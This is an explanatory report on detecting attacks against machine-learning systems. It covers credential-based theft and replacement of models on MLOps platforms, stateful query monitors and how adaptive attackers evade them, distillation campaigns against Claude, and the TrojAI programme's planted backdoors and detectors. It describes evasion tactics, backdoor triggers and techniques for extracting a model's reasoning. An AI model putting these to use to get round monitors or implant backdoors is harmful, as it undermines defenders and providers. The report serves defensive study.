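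A model-training platform, or MLOps (machine learning operations) platform, is a service for training, storing and deploying models. A data scientist usually works in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The code reads a dataset and starts a training job on rented computers in the cloud. The job saves the trained model as files in a storage area, and the best version gets an entry in the model registry, the catalogue from which staff choose models to deploy. The platform also holds the passwords and access keys that connect these parts, sometimes in plain text inside the notebooks.

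An intruder who logs in as a data scientist can therefore steal a model by downloading it. Downloading requires no knowledge of machine learning and gives an exact copy, which theft through queries may not. IBM calls this "model extraction", although the NIST taxonomy uses that term for theft through queries.

Replacing a model can be just as simple. Some file formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can carry commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. If an intruder overwrites a model saved in such a format, the company's servers will run the intruder's commands the next time they load it. IBM calls this model poisoning, but the harmful part is ordinary code rather than a backdoor in the model's predictions.

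### The attacks

*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, covered Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and BigML, a smaller commercial platform. Hawkins's follow-up, *Becoming the trainer*, covered Azure again, along with Amazon's SageMaker and the open-source program MLflow, which tracks training runs and stores models.

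The attacks start from valid credentials. In the Azure example, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login and receives an access token. For BigML, the attacker finds a key in a public code repository, and for Vertex AI, the attacker breaks into the company network and takes tokens from an engineer's workstation. Like Microsoft's exercise on its Azure service, the simulations do not test whether anyone would notice the credentials being stolen.

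It also leaves out attackers who need no credentials. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey that uses ATLAS to classify attacks on these platforms, describes the ShadowRay incident, in which weak authentication let attackers take over computing resources and copy out data. A rule that flags odd behaviour by a known user might have nothing to examine in such a case.

Once logged in, IBM's attackers used MLOKit, a tool the team wrote and released publicly. It checks that the credentials work, lists the projects, datasets and models they give access to, and downloads the ones the user selects. It uses the same programming interface that customers use, so most individual requests look legitimate. By June 2025 MLOKit could also attack notebooks and replace models.

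The follow-up lists the minimum permissions for each SageMaker attack. Copying a model takes read-only access to SageMaker and to S3, Amazon's file storage service. Replacing one takes full access to S3 but only read access to SageMaker. A company that carefully controls who edits its model registry could therefore still leave its models exposed if too many people can write to the storage behind it.

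Another SageMaker attack requires administrator rights. The tool stops a notebook's computer, attaches a start-up script and restarts the computer. The script then gives the attacker full control of the machine. Hawkins also describes a less direct attack, in which the attacker edits a project file in the company's code repository and waits for the training platform to fetch and run it. The platform would log this as a routine automated run, and the suspicious edit would appear only in the repository's history.

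### Where each action leaves a record

IBM's rules specify the log events they require, and the cloud providers' documentation explains which of those events customers get by default.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records activity in a service called CloudTrail. CloudTrail keeps management events, such as listing models, for 90 days with no set-up. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, customers have to switch on logging for data events, such as downloading files from S3 or uploading them to it, and pay extra for it.

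Azure collects less by default. Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* explains that customers must create a separate setting for each resource whose detailed logs they want to keep. A team would need one for the machine learning workspace and another for the storage account that holds the model files. Google always records changes to a platform's settings, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* notes that customers cannot turn this log off. But customers have to enable the Data Access logs, which cover reading settings as well as reading and writing data, as Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains. (Google now calls Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.)

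| Simulated action | Platform | Record | On by default? | IBM's rule or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding models | SageMaker | Management events | Yes | Use as part of the rule for copying a model |
| Finding models | Azure | Workspace log of access to models | No | Use the published rule for model reconnaissance |
| Finding models | MLflow | Web server's access log | No | Turn on the log and search for requests that list model versions |
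| Copying training data | Azure | Workspace and storage logs | No | Use the published rule for dataset theft |
| Finding or copying a model | Vertex AI | Data Access logs | No | Turn on the logs and alert on unusual activity |
| Copying a model | SageMaker | Management events for the search, data events for the download | Search yes, download no | Look for one identity at one network address that lists, inspects and downloads models within 24 hours |
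| Copying a model | Azure | Workspace and storage logs | No | Use the published rule for model theft |
| Copying a model | MLflow | Web server's access log | No | Turn on the log and search for requests that fetch model files |
| Replacing a model | SageMaker | The same events, plus a data event for the upload | Search yes, download and upload no | Use the rule for copying, with an upload added |
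| Replacing a model | Azure | Workspace logs of access to models and datastores, and storage logs | No | Look for files read and written alongside reads of the model and datastore records |
| Changing a notebook's start-up script | SageMaker | Management events | Yes | Look for one identity at one address that performs all five steps within 24 hours |

The SageMaker rules for copying and replacing a model would find nothing in an account with default settings. Each rule requires a complete set of events, including the download, which CloudTrail does not record by default. CloudTrail would still record the attacker listing the models, but that event alone would not produce a match. A team that never tested the rule could mistake the empty result for a sign that no attack had occurred, and simulating a single theft would expose the problem.

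Only the start-up script rule relies entirely on events that AWS records by default. To use it, the team still has to send the log somewhere that can run IBM's query, and CloudTrail's own SQL query service costs extra.

To limit what a thief can do, Hawkins and Thompson recommend that BigML customers require a second login factor, give each key access only to what it needs and, because the keys never expire, replace them often. Hawkins also advises companies to check that their model files have not been altered. A company could store a digital fingerprint of each model when training finishes and compare it with the file's fingerprint before deployment. This would reveal a replaced file even if the attacker's actions left no log entries, unless the attacker could also change the stored fingerprint.

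### How specific the rules are

Data scientists browse the registry, open a model's details and download it as part of their normal work, which is nearly the same sequence that the SageMaker theft rule looks for. Suppose a company has 40 data scientists and each does this once a week. If every such download matched the rule, the company would get about eight alerts per working day, or 2,000 a year. With one real theft that year, the rule's precision would be about 0.05%.

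Whether this would happen depends on the rule's other requirement, a request that checks whether the storage area keeps old versions of its files. IBM's simulated attack included this request, but a file can be downloaded without it. If data scientists' usual software also makes the request, the rule will produce many false alarms. If MLOKit makes it and the usual software does not, there will be few false alarms, but partly because the rule matches MLOKit's particular behaviour, which is the danger Siva Kumar saw in testing with common attack tools. Hawkins does not report which case applies, though a team could find out by running the query on a month of ordinary logs.

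One of the MLflow searches matches the word "mlokit" in the access log, so it detects only that tool. It is useful for checking that the log works, but little help in detecting attackers who don't use the tool. The other MLflow searches are too broad, because they match every request to list model versions or fetch a model file, including legitimate ones.

Hawkins's Azure rule for replaced models combines events that share a subscription and a resource group, which is a set of cloud resources that a company manages together, while the SageMaker rules require a single identity and network address. In a busy resource group, one person reading a model record and another saving a file might together look like an attack. The Azure query's results include the user account, so an analyst could check whether one person did both.

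The account name is not always enough to identify a person. AWS's *Logging and monitoring* explains that CloudTrail by default records the role people use in SageMaker's Studio environment. If ten data scientists share a role, their activity looks like one person's, which makes accidental matches more likely and leaves the analyst unsure whose credentials an attacker stole. Customers can change a setting to include each user's name in the log. Google's logs have a similar limitation. They record the individual caller when ordinary user credentials are used, but Google Cloud notes that standard API keys work through a single linked service account.

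### What IBM measured

Hawkins ran the SageMaker and Azure queries after his own attacks, and the queries found them. The screenshots show the compromised account and, for Azure, the files it replaced. This is good evidence that the attacks leave traces in the logs that someone who knows what to look for can find, but much weaker evidence that a security team would notice an attack. Neither publication reports a detection rate, false positive rate or time to detection, and neither describes on-duty defenders who were unaware of the attack.

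IBM showed that collection, one of the stages described earlier, is possible, and it offered rules for the next stage. It did not test whether an analyst would understand the alert or whether anyone would act on it. Two of the follow-up's seven scenarios have no query of their own: taking a password from a notebook, and reaching SageMaker through an edited file in the code repository.

In his conference slides, *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), Hawkins describes himself as a specialist in offensive security and says he is not a detection engineer, so the rules are best read as a starting point that a defender still has to adjust and test. The slides list fewer rules for SageMaker than for Azure. The Azure rules cover finding, copying and tampering with both datasets and models, while the SageMaker rules cover only model theft, model poisoning and the start-up script.

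IBM may have better evidence that it has not published. Hawkins writes that he and his colleagues carried out the follow-up's scenarios in paid work for clients. Those clients had real defenders and real background traffic, so the results could show how often anyone noticed the attacks, but the published demonstrations do not include them. Hawkins also recommends that testers replace models outside the production environment. This is sensible because the simplest version of the attack destroys the model it replaces, but testers cannot use an environment with little background traffic to measure how many false alarms a rule would cause in normal use.

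IBM sells these exercises, so it benefits when companies worry about their training platforms. This matters little for its claims about logs, which anyone can check against the providers' documentation or by repeating the attack, but more for its claims about the threat. Hawkins and Thompson write that attackers are pursuing "private toolkits" for these platforms but give no example of one. They cite an incident in which attackers planted malicious code in more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The incident shows that attackers use model files to run code, but not how often they break into a company's training platform with stolen credentials.

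### Later work on the same logs

In its first study, IBM said there was a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. Some commercial products now fill part of that gap. For example, Palo Alto Networks has an alert called *Unusual AI dataset modification*, with instructions for analysts to examine the changed datasets and identify the affected models. A customer would still have to make some test changes to learn how many of them the alert catches.

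The platforms' standard alerts can be meant to keep the service running rather than to detect attacks. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Machine Learning* recommends three alerts, which fire when a model fails to deploy, when average use of the computing quota exceeds 90%, or when a computer in the cluster becomes unusable. An intruder who quietly downloaded a model would be unlikely to trigger any of them.

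The closest independent test, by the security company Permiso, concerns Google Cloud's logs in general. Permiso removed audit logging from all services in a Google Cloud organisation, as an attacker might do to avoid detection, and examined the resulting log entry. A field that detection rules might rely on behaved inconsistently, and Permiso concluded that documentation alone is not a sound basis for writing rules. This is relevant to Vertex AI, where a team that loses its Data Access logs also loses the records IBM recommends watching.

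NHIMG's commentary *GCP serviceData gaps expose a cloud detection blind spot* describes how details of a dangerous change can be lost between Google's log viewer and the system a company's analysts use. It advises teams to perform controlled administrative actions and compare the two records. If the fields that identify a dangerous change are missing from the analysts' copy, a rule that depends on them won't trigger, even though the original log contains the evidence. The same comparison would work for a simulated model theft. A team could download a dummy model at a known time, find the event in the cloud provider's log, and check whether it reached the analysts with the user, address and file name intact.

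## Monitoring the queries sent to an image classifier

An attacker who cannot get into a company's training platform may still be able to send queries to the finished model. Google and the AI company Clarifai, for example, let customers upload pictures to an image classifier, which returns labels such as "dog" or "truck". *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that such a service could compare each new query with earlier ones to catch someone preparing an evasion attack.

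Over the next five years, researchers tested this idea, mostly on small images and against simulated attackers. The field has since moved on. The large query campaigns that AI companies reported in 2025 and 2026 were attempts to copy language models, and the companies look for different signs of attack. But the older experiments have an advantage over the companies' reports because the researchers knew exactly which queries were attacks.

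### Looking for near-copies

A black-box attacker does not know in advance which slight changes to a picture will make the model misclassify it. Many attacks therefore send a batch of slightly different versions, use the model's answers to choose a promising small change, apply it and repeat the process. This produces hundreds or thousands of nearly identical queries, which ordinary customers have little reason to send. Detectors that examined each picture separately had mostly failed, so Chen and colleagues looked for sequences of similar queries instead.

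The monitor stores each account's recent queries and compares them using an encoder, a small neural network that turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the encoder to give similar lists to rotated, shifted or brightened versions of the same picture. Comparing pixels alone is not enough, because a trivial edit can greatly change their values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a small colour picture by 0.05 moves it a distance of 2.77, although it still shows the same thing.

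Call the new query *x*, the encoder *E* and the *k* stored queries closest to *x* *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. The monitor calculates the average distance

*D*(*x*) = (‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*q*₁)‖ + … + ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*q*ₖ)‖) / *k*

and flags the query if *D*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*.

For example, suppose *k* = 3 and *τ* = 1. If the three closest stored queries are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the monitor flags the new query. If a customer accidentally uploads the same photo twice, the three closest stored queries to the second upload might be at distances of 0, 5 and 7. The average is then 4, so the monitor does not flag the upload. Averaging over several neighbours therefore prevents an occasional repeat from triggering a flag.

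Chen and colleagues used *k* = 50. They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if these were sent as queries in random order, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a customer who sent 10,000 unrelated pictures might set off about ten false alarms, and one would be enough to lose the account, since they proposed cancelling an account after a detection. They also suggested that the service could wait for a random number of further queries before the ban, so that attackers could not tell which query had triggered it.

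The researchers tested the monitor on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They ran two existing black-box attacks and counted how often the monitor detected them, because each detection would force the attacker to open a new account. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but one needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, while the other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288.

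Both results amount to one detection for every 51 queries. The monitor must store 50 queries before it can flag anything, and it can clear its store after each detection, so it detected these attacks almost as soon as it could each time. Attacks that Chen and colleagues designed to disguise the similarity between their queries still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

By the same arithmetic, an attack that needs 50 queries or fewer will never trigger the monitor, and one that needs 100 will use up only about two accounts. Attacks now need far fewer queries than they did in 2019. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) beat this monitor with an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack.

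The monitor also cannot detect attackers preparing offline on a substitute model, as Microsoft's red team did in its Azure exercise. Chen and colleagues recommended combining their monitor with a separate defence against attacks prepared this way.

### The simulation by Eykholt and colleagues

In 2022 Huiying Li and colleagues published Blacklight, a monitor that checks each query against a single store of past queries from all customers, so opening more accounts does not help the attacker. Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most tiny changes. It then computes a digital fingerprint for each of many overlapping stretches of the picture and keeps 50 of the fingerprints. By default, two pictures count as near-copies if they share about half of their fingerprints. Blacklight rejects a query if the store contains even one near-copy of it.

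In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used Blacklight to support a broader argument that researchers had been judging defences against attackers who could send unlimited queries to an unmonitored model. A real service can monitor its queries, so they simulated how visible the attacks would be.

The experiment used two versions of the same CIFAR-10 classifier, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, a model also learns from altered pictures with the correct labels. This makes it harder to fool but less accurate on normal pictures. Here, accuracy on normal pictures fell from 93% to 83%.

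Each setting had 100 trials, and each trial started from a randomly chosen picture that the model had classified correctly. The white-box attack used the model's internal calculations to choose each change, and the black-box attack used only the model's answers. Without a monitor, both attacks succeeded in every trial.

The researchers then added three detectors, each of which stored the last 50 queries. The first flagged a picture if every pixel value was within 8/255 of the corresponding value in a stored picture. The second used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar pictures the same short code. The third was Blacklight. The attacker won a trial by getting a wrong label before an alarm, and the defender won if the alarm came first.

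| Attacks caught out of 100 | White-box, ordinary model | White-box, adversarially trained | Black-box, ordinary model | Black-box, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 65 | 94 | 66 | 76 |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 51 | 87 | 83 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 93 | 76 | 87 |

Blacklight detected 93 of the white-box attacks on the adversarially trained model but only 59 of those on the ordinary model. The 95% intervals, about 86% to 97% and 49% to 68%, do not overlap, so chance does not explain the gap.

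The difference came from the models. The white-box attack proceeds in rounds, and the first altered picture has no earlier version in the store to match, so the monitor is unlikely to detect the attack before the second round. An ordinary model often mislabels the picture in the first round, which ends the attack. The pixel detector's results show this most clearly. On the ordinary model, all 35 of the attacks it missed succeeded in the first round, and it caught the other 65 in the second. Adversarial training makes an attack less likely to succeed in one round. Without a monitor, the attack took an average of 6.9 rounds on the adversarially trained model, compared with 2.2 on the ordinary one.

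The detection rate of this kind of monitor depends on the model as well as the monitor. If a company replaced its classifier with a more accurate but more fragile one, the detection rate could drop even though the monitor hadn't changed. A filter that checks each input separately would not have this problem.

The white-box figures are also less realistic. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could run a private copy and send no test queries, and Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that a public service is highly unlikely to reveal such information. The black-box results are a better guide to what a provider might face. In those tests, Blacklight caught 87 and 76 attacks out of 100.

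The simulation made detection harder than necessary because the detectors examined only one picture per round, although the white-box attack made about three queries per round and the black-box attack about six. A monitor that examined every query might have caught some attacks sooner.

The memory was also small, holding only 50 queries. When the researchers had the white-box attacker mix harmless pictures in with the altered ones, Blacklight's catches fell from 93 to as few as 75, and they report that nearly every attack succeeded once enough harmless pictures pushed the altered ones out of memory. A service with a million requests a day would fill a memory of that size in about four seconds. Blacklight's designers intended it to store about a day's queries. They estimated that an attacker who kept waiting for the daily reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

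### False alarms when many people share a service

Comparing queries across customers raises the risk that one customer's harmless picture will match another's. To test this, Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on harmless data consisting of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 recordings of spoken commands, and found no false matches. The landmark photographs were a fairly demanding test because many of them show the same building.

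By the rule of three, no matches among 117,577 photographs would put the false positive rate below about 0.003%. This assumes that real queries resemble the collection, but research collections seldom contain many copies of the same file. Customers resend a picture when the connection fails, take several shots of the same scene or upload an image that is spreading on social media. Any of these could trigger Blacklight, since it needs only one match.

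In a larger test, Feng and colleagues ran Blacklight on about a million pictures from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from and measured a false positive rate of 0.2%. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would produce about 20 false matches, but Eykholt and colleagues found none. The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the store, since a new picture has more chances to match when more pictures are stored. With a 0.2% rate, a service that gets a million requests a day would raise 2,000 false alerts daily, and because attacks are rare, nearly all its alerts would be false.

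### The limit on detection

A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived a mathematical limit on how well a monitor can catch attacks without flagging harmless queries in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They considered an attacker who adds random noise to a picture to learn how the model responds.

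The false positive rate limits the threshold. If harmless pictures lie a distance *M* apart on average, a monitor with a very large threshold would treat most of them as near-copies. The threshold in turn limits how much noise the monitor can detect, because enough noise moves a picture farther from the original than the threshold allows. The encoder also stretches some distances more than others. If it multiplies distances by at least *K*ₗ and at most *K*ᵤ, the ratio *K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ measures how uneven the stretching is.

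Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *δ* the noise. Then

*d* ≤ Pr( ‖*δ*‖ ≤ (*K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ) · *M* / (1 − *f*) ).

In words, the monitor cannot catch a larger share of the noisy pictures than the share whose noise is shorter than the distance on the right. For a picture with *n* pixel values and noise with a standard deviation of *β*, the probability can be written as

*d* ≤ γ(*n*/2, *r*²/2) / Γ(*n*/2), where *r* = (*K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ) · *M* / (*β*(1 − *f*)).

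Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Reducing *f* makes *r* smaller and lowers the upper limit on detection. Increasing *β* has the same effect, so an attacker who spreads the queries out is harder to catch.

The formula shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to give a useful number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 0.55. If harmless pictures were 15 apart on average, the limit on the right would be at least 15. Nearly all of the noise would be shorter than that, so the formula would allow a detection rate of almost 100%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the limit by less than 1%.

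The formula also defines *f* as the chance that two harmless pictures match, but a real monitor compares each query with every picture in its store. If that chance were one in a billion and the store held a million pictures, a harmless query would have about a 0.1% chance of matching at least one. A provider that enlarges the store to stop attackers from waiting until their earlier queries are deleted has to accept more false alarms or use a stricter threshold.

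Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar monitor, PIHA, on collections of up to a million pictures. In every setting, catching more of the noisy pictures meant accepting more false alarms, and the trade-off became worse as the noise increased. But adding noise to spread out the queries also made the attacker's estimates of the best direction less accurate. The experiments did not measure how many extra queries an attacker would need to make up for this.

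### Whether attackers would pay the price

Feng and colleagues tested adapted attacks on four such monitors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. For each monitor, at least one attack had a success rate of 99% or more.

In response to this kind of result, Eykholt and colleagues argued that real attackers do not know a monitor's settings and that finding them out is risky. An attacker who underestimates the monitor's memory sets off an alarm, and one who overestimates it wastes time and money on extra queries. Even a monitor that fails to stop an attack may slow it enough for the defenders to respond.

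The argument about secrecy is weak for these attacks, because Feng and colleagues did not tell their simulated attackers which monitor was in use, or whether there was one at all. The monitors also added little to the cost of an attack. On CIFAR-10, one attack needed about 900 queries against an unprotected model and 1,540 against Blacklight. At the prices of the time, about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost was about $18.

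Defenders could not easily stop these attacks by adjusting the detection threshold either. When Feng and colleagues loosened Blacklight's threshold to catch less similar queries, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

The argument about time to respond is stronger. The 99% is an attack success rate, not a rate of missed attacks. The monitors in these tests could reject queries or ban accounts, but nobody was reading the alerts. If an attack had queries rejected before it succeeded, an analyst could have found those rejections. Eykholt and colleagues point out that even attacks designed for stealth made a few hundred queries that could alert a defender. Whether anyone would notice a few hundred alerts depends on how many false ones surround them, and none of these studies tested that with real analysts.

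The approach also works less well for other kinds of data. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested earlier monitors on models that detect malicious software and found that those relying on similarity were much less effective. Attacks on these models change their inputs in larger jumps, because features such as whether a program uses a particular system function can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Rashid and Such instead combined several signals, such as which features a series of queries had in common, and reported that this cut successful evasion by more than 80%.

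### Detecting attempts to copy a model

Someone copying a model has less need for near-identical queries, because varied queries reveal more of what the model can do. But some early methods for copying image models built each query by slightly altering the previous one, which made them detectable. Hooda and colleagues cite a monitor that could force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

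Copying a language model usually means distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but most providers' terms forbid competitors from doing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says OpenAI has been drawing attention to unauthorised distillation since early 2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. In June, according to *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), Anthropic told US senators that another Chinese company, Alibaba, had used nearly 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26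 exchanges per account per day, which many programmers would exceed, so a monitor that looked at each account separately could easily have missed the campaign.

These numbers also weaken an assumption behind the 2019 monitor. Chen and colleagues expected the cost of opening accounts, each of which might need a credit card or phone number, to deter attackers. Their least efficient attack would have needed more than 6,000 accounts to alter one picture. Anthropic describes a single reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The network mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers, much as the simulated attacker had hidden altered pictures among harmless ones.

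Anthropic's detection relied on patterns across accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst would look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it would look suspicious if they came from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all targeted the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it has built classifiers for such patterns and tools for finding coordinated accounts.

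Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the time to detection is unknown. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began or how many of its more than 13 million exchanges came before the detection.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The US government has made similar accusations. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes campaigns spread across several providers so that no provider would see the whole pattern. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. They also ask AI companies, cloud platforms and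 resellers to share what they find. A store of queries shared by all of one company's customers, as in Blacklight, would cover only part of such a campaign.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. One lab had sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. This is direct evidence that real attackers will spend time and queries learning how a defence behaves. But sending 12,000 unusual requests also gave Anthropic something to detect, as Eykholt and colleagues would have predicted.

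In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collected by about 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1% and notes that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests the system blocks. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service that receives 100 million a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

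The reduction measures prevention more than detection. Anthropic can count only the copying it knows about, so if some copiers switched to methods it cannot recognise, the data they collected would be missing from the total and the defences would appear to have improved. A provider could avoid this problem by running a copying campaign of its own. For example, its red team could open 200 test accounts, spread the campaign across them and keep the list of accounts from the staff who monitor traffic. The provider could then count how many accounts the monitoring flagged and how many answers the team had collected by the time each alert appeared.

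## The TrojAI programme: planting backdoors to test detectors

A backdoor leaves no trace in a model's query log until someone uses the trigger, so a company that buys or downloads a finished model has to examine the model itself to find a backdoor before an attacker uses it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called TrojAI to develop and test tools that do this automatically. It announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026.

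*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how testers from NIST and three other organisations built 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams wrote detectors, which are programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. The testers knew which models had backdoors, so they could score each detector. The researchers who built the detectors co-wrote the report, but NIST ran the official tests on its own computers.

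### How the tests worked

TrojAI ran in rounds, each devoted to one type of model, starting with image classifiers in June 2020. In 2021 the testers added models for language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and in 2022 they added models that find objects in a picture. Later rounds covered malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error to move through a simulated world. Large language models were added in April 2024. They account for 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%.

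In the early image rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes. They stuck a small coloured polygon on some of the signs, gave those pictures a wrong label and trained a model on the mixture. The model then classified ordinary signs correctly but misclassified one type of sign whenever the polygon was on it. The testers often put the polygon on other types of sign too, with the correct labels, so that the model would respond only to the exact combination of sign and polygon.

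Other triggers worked only in a certain position or colour, and some tinted the whole picture like an Instagram filter. In one object-detection model, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others. In a simulated world with patches of lava, an agent that normally avoided the lava would walk into it after seeing five lava squares in the shape of a cross.

The testers split most rounds into three sets of models. They published the training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the other two sets secret, using the test set for the official scores and the holdout set to check those scores. The training sets shrank from 1,000 models in June 2020 to 12 in April 2024, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

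To enter, a team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on the test set with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which was also open to teams outside the programme. Each team could submit about once every 12 hours.

The test set's secrecy matters because researchers with access to the models could have studied each one by hand and adjusted their detector until it gave the right answers. The score would then have been a poor measure of how the detector would handle a model its makers had never seen. Even with a secret set, a team that submits repeatedly learns from each score which changes help. If a detector does much better on the test set than on the holdout set, its makers have probably fitted it to the test set.

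### How the detectors were scored

In the early rounds, the main measure was cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how far its probability is from the truth. If *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and *p* is the detector's probability of a backdoor, then the penalty for one model is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The score is the average loss over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target for the early rounds was half that, 0.345. Confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor, the loss for that model is 2.3. At 0.999 it is 6.9, and at 1 it is infinite. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving their detectors.

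The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible alarm threshold. It has a simpler interpretation. If *p*₊ is the detector's output for a randomly chosen backdoored model and *p*₋ is its output for a randomly chosen clean one, then

AUC = Pr(*p*₊ > *p*₋) + ½ Pr(*p*₊ = *p*₋).

For example, suppose a detector gives two backdoored models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

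AUC is a fair way to compare detectors, but a buyer also has to choose a threshold, and an AUC of 0.9 does not show how many clean models the detector would flag at that threshold. Half of TrojAI's test models are backdoored, whereas almost all the models that a company screens are likely to be clean, so a larger share of the models flagged at the same threshold would be false alarms.

### Looking for anomalies in the weights

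Weight analysis, one of the two main detection methods, examines only the suspect model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and doesn't run the model.

The detector first reduces each layer's weights to a few summary statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. It may also calculate the singular values of the weights, arranged as a matrix. The researchers collect these statistics from many models that they know to be clean or backdoored, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then classify a new model in seconds.

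Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found one reason this can work. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger has to make the classifier label any picture a "speed limit" sign, the speed limit row must respond to a much wider range of pictures than the other rows, and it accumulates unusually large positive weights. The researchers added up the weights in each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If the sums were 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, the result would be 17/20, or 0.85, which makes the last row suspicious.

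The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two models can behave identically and still store their weights in different orders. Models adapted from the same public model mostly keep its order, so a detector can compare them weight by weight. Models trained from scratch don't share an order, so sorting their weights by size before comparing them can help. For one group of digit classifiers, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and on one group of TrojAI's traffic sign models it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

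How the testers built the models affected how hard the backdoors were to find. Reese and colleagues write that adapting many models from a single source made detection significantly easier, so the testers trained models from scratch where they could. They could not afford to do this for large language models.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector examined all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. However, the method needs labelled models similar to the suspect one, and it works less well on large models, where a backdoor can be spread thinly over many weights. It also produces only a probability that a backdoor exists, which does not prove that there is one or show what it does.

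### Working backwards to the trigger

The other main method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Take some clean pictures of one class, such as stop signs, and choose a target class, such as speed limit signs.
2. Add the same faint patch to every picture and run the pictures through the model.
3. Calculate how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for "speed limit", and change the pixels in the direction that raises it.
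4. Repeat this many times, with a penalty for large patches.
5. Do the same for other pairs of classes and compare the results. If a tiny patch turns nearly every stop sign into a speed limit sign, while other pairs need large patches, the model probably has a backdoor.

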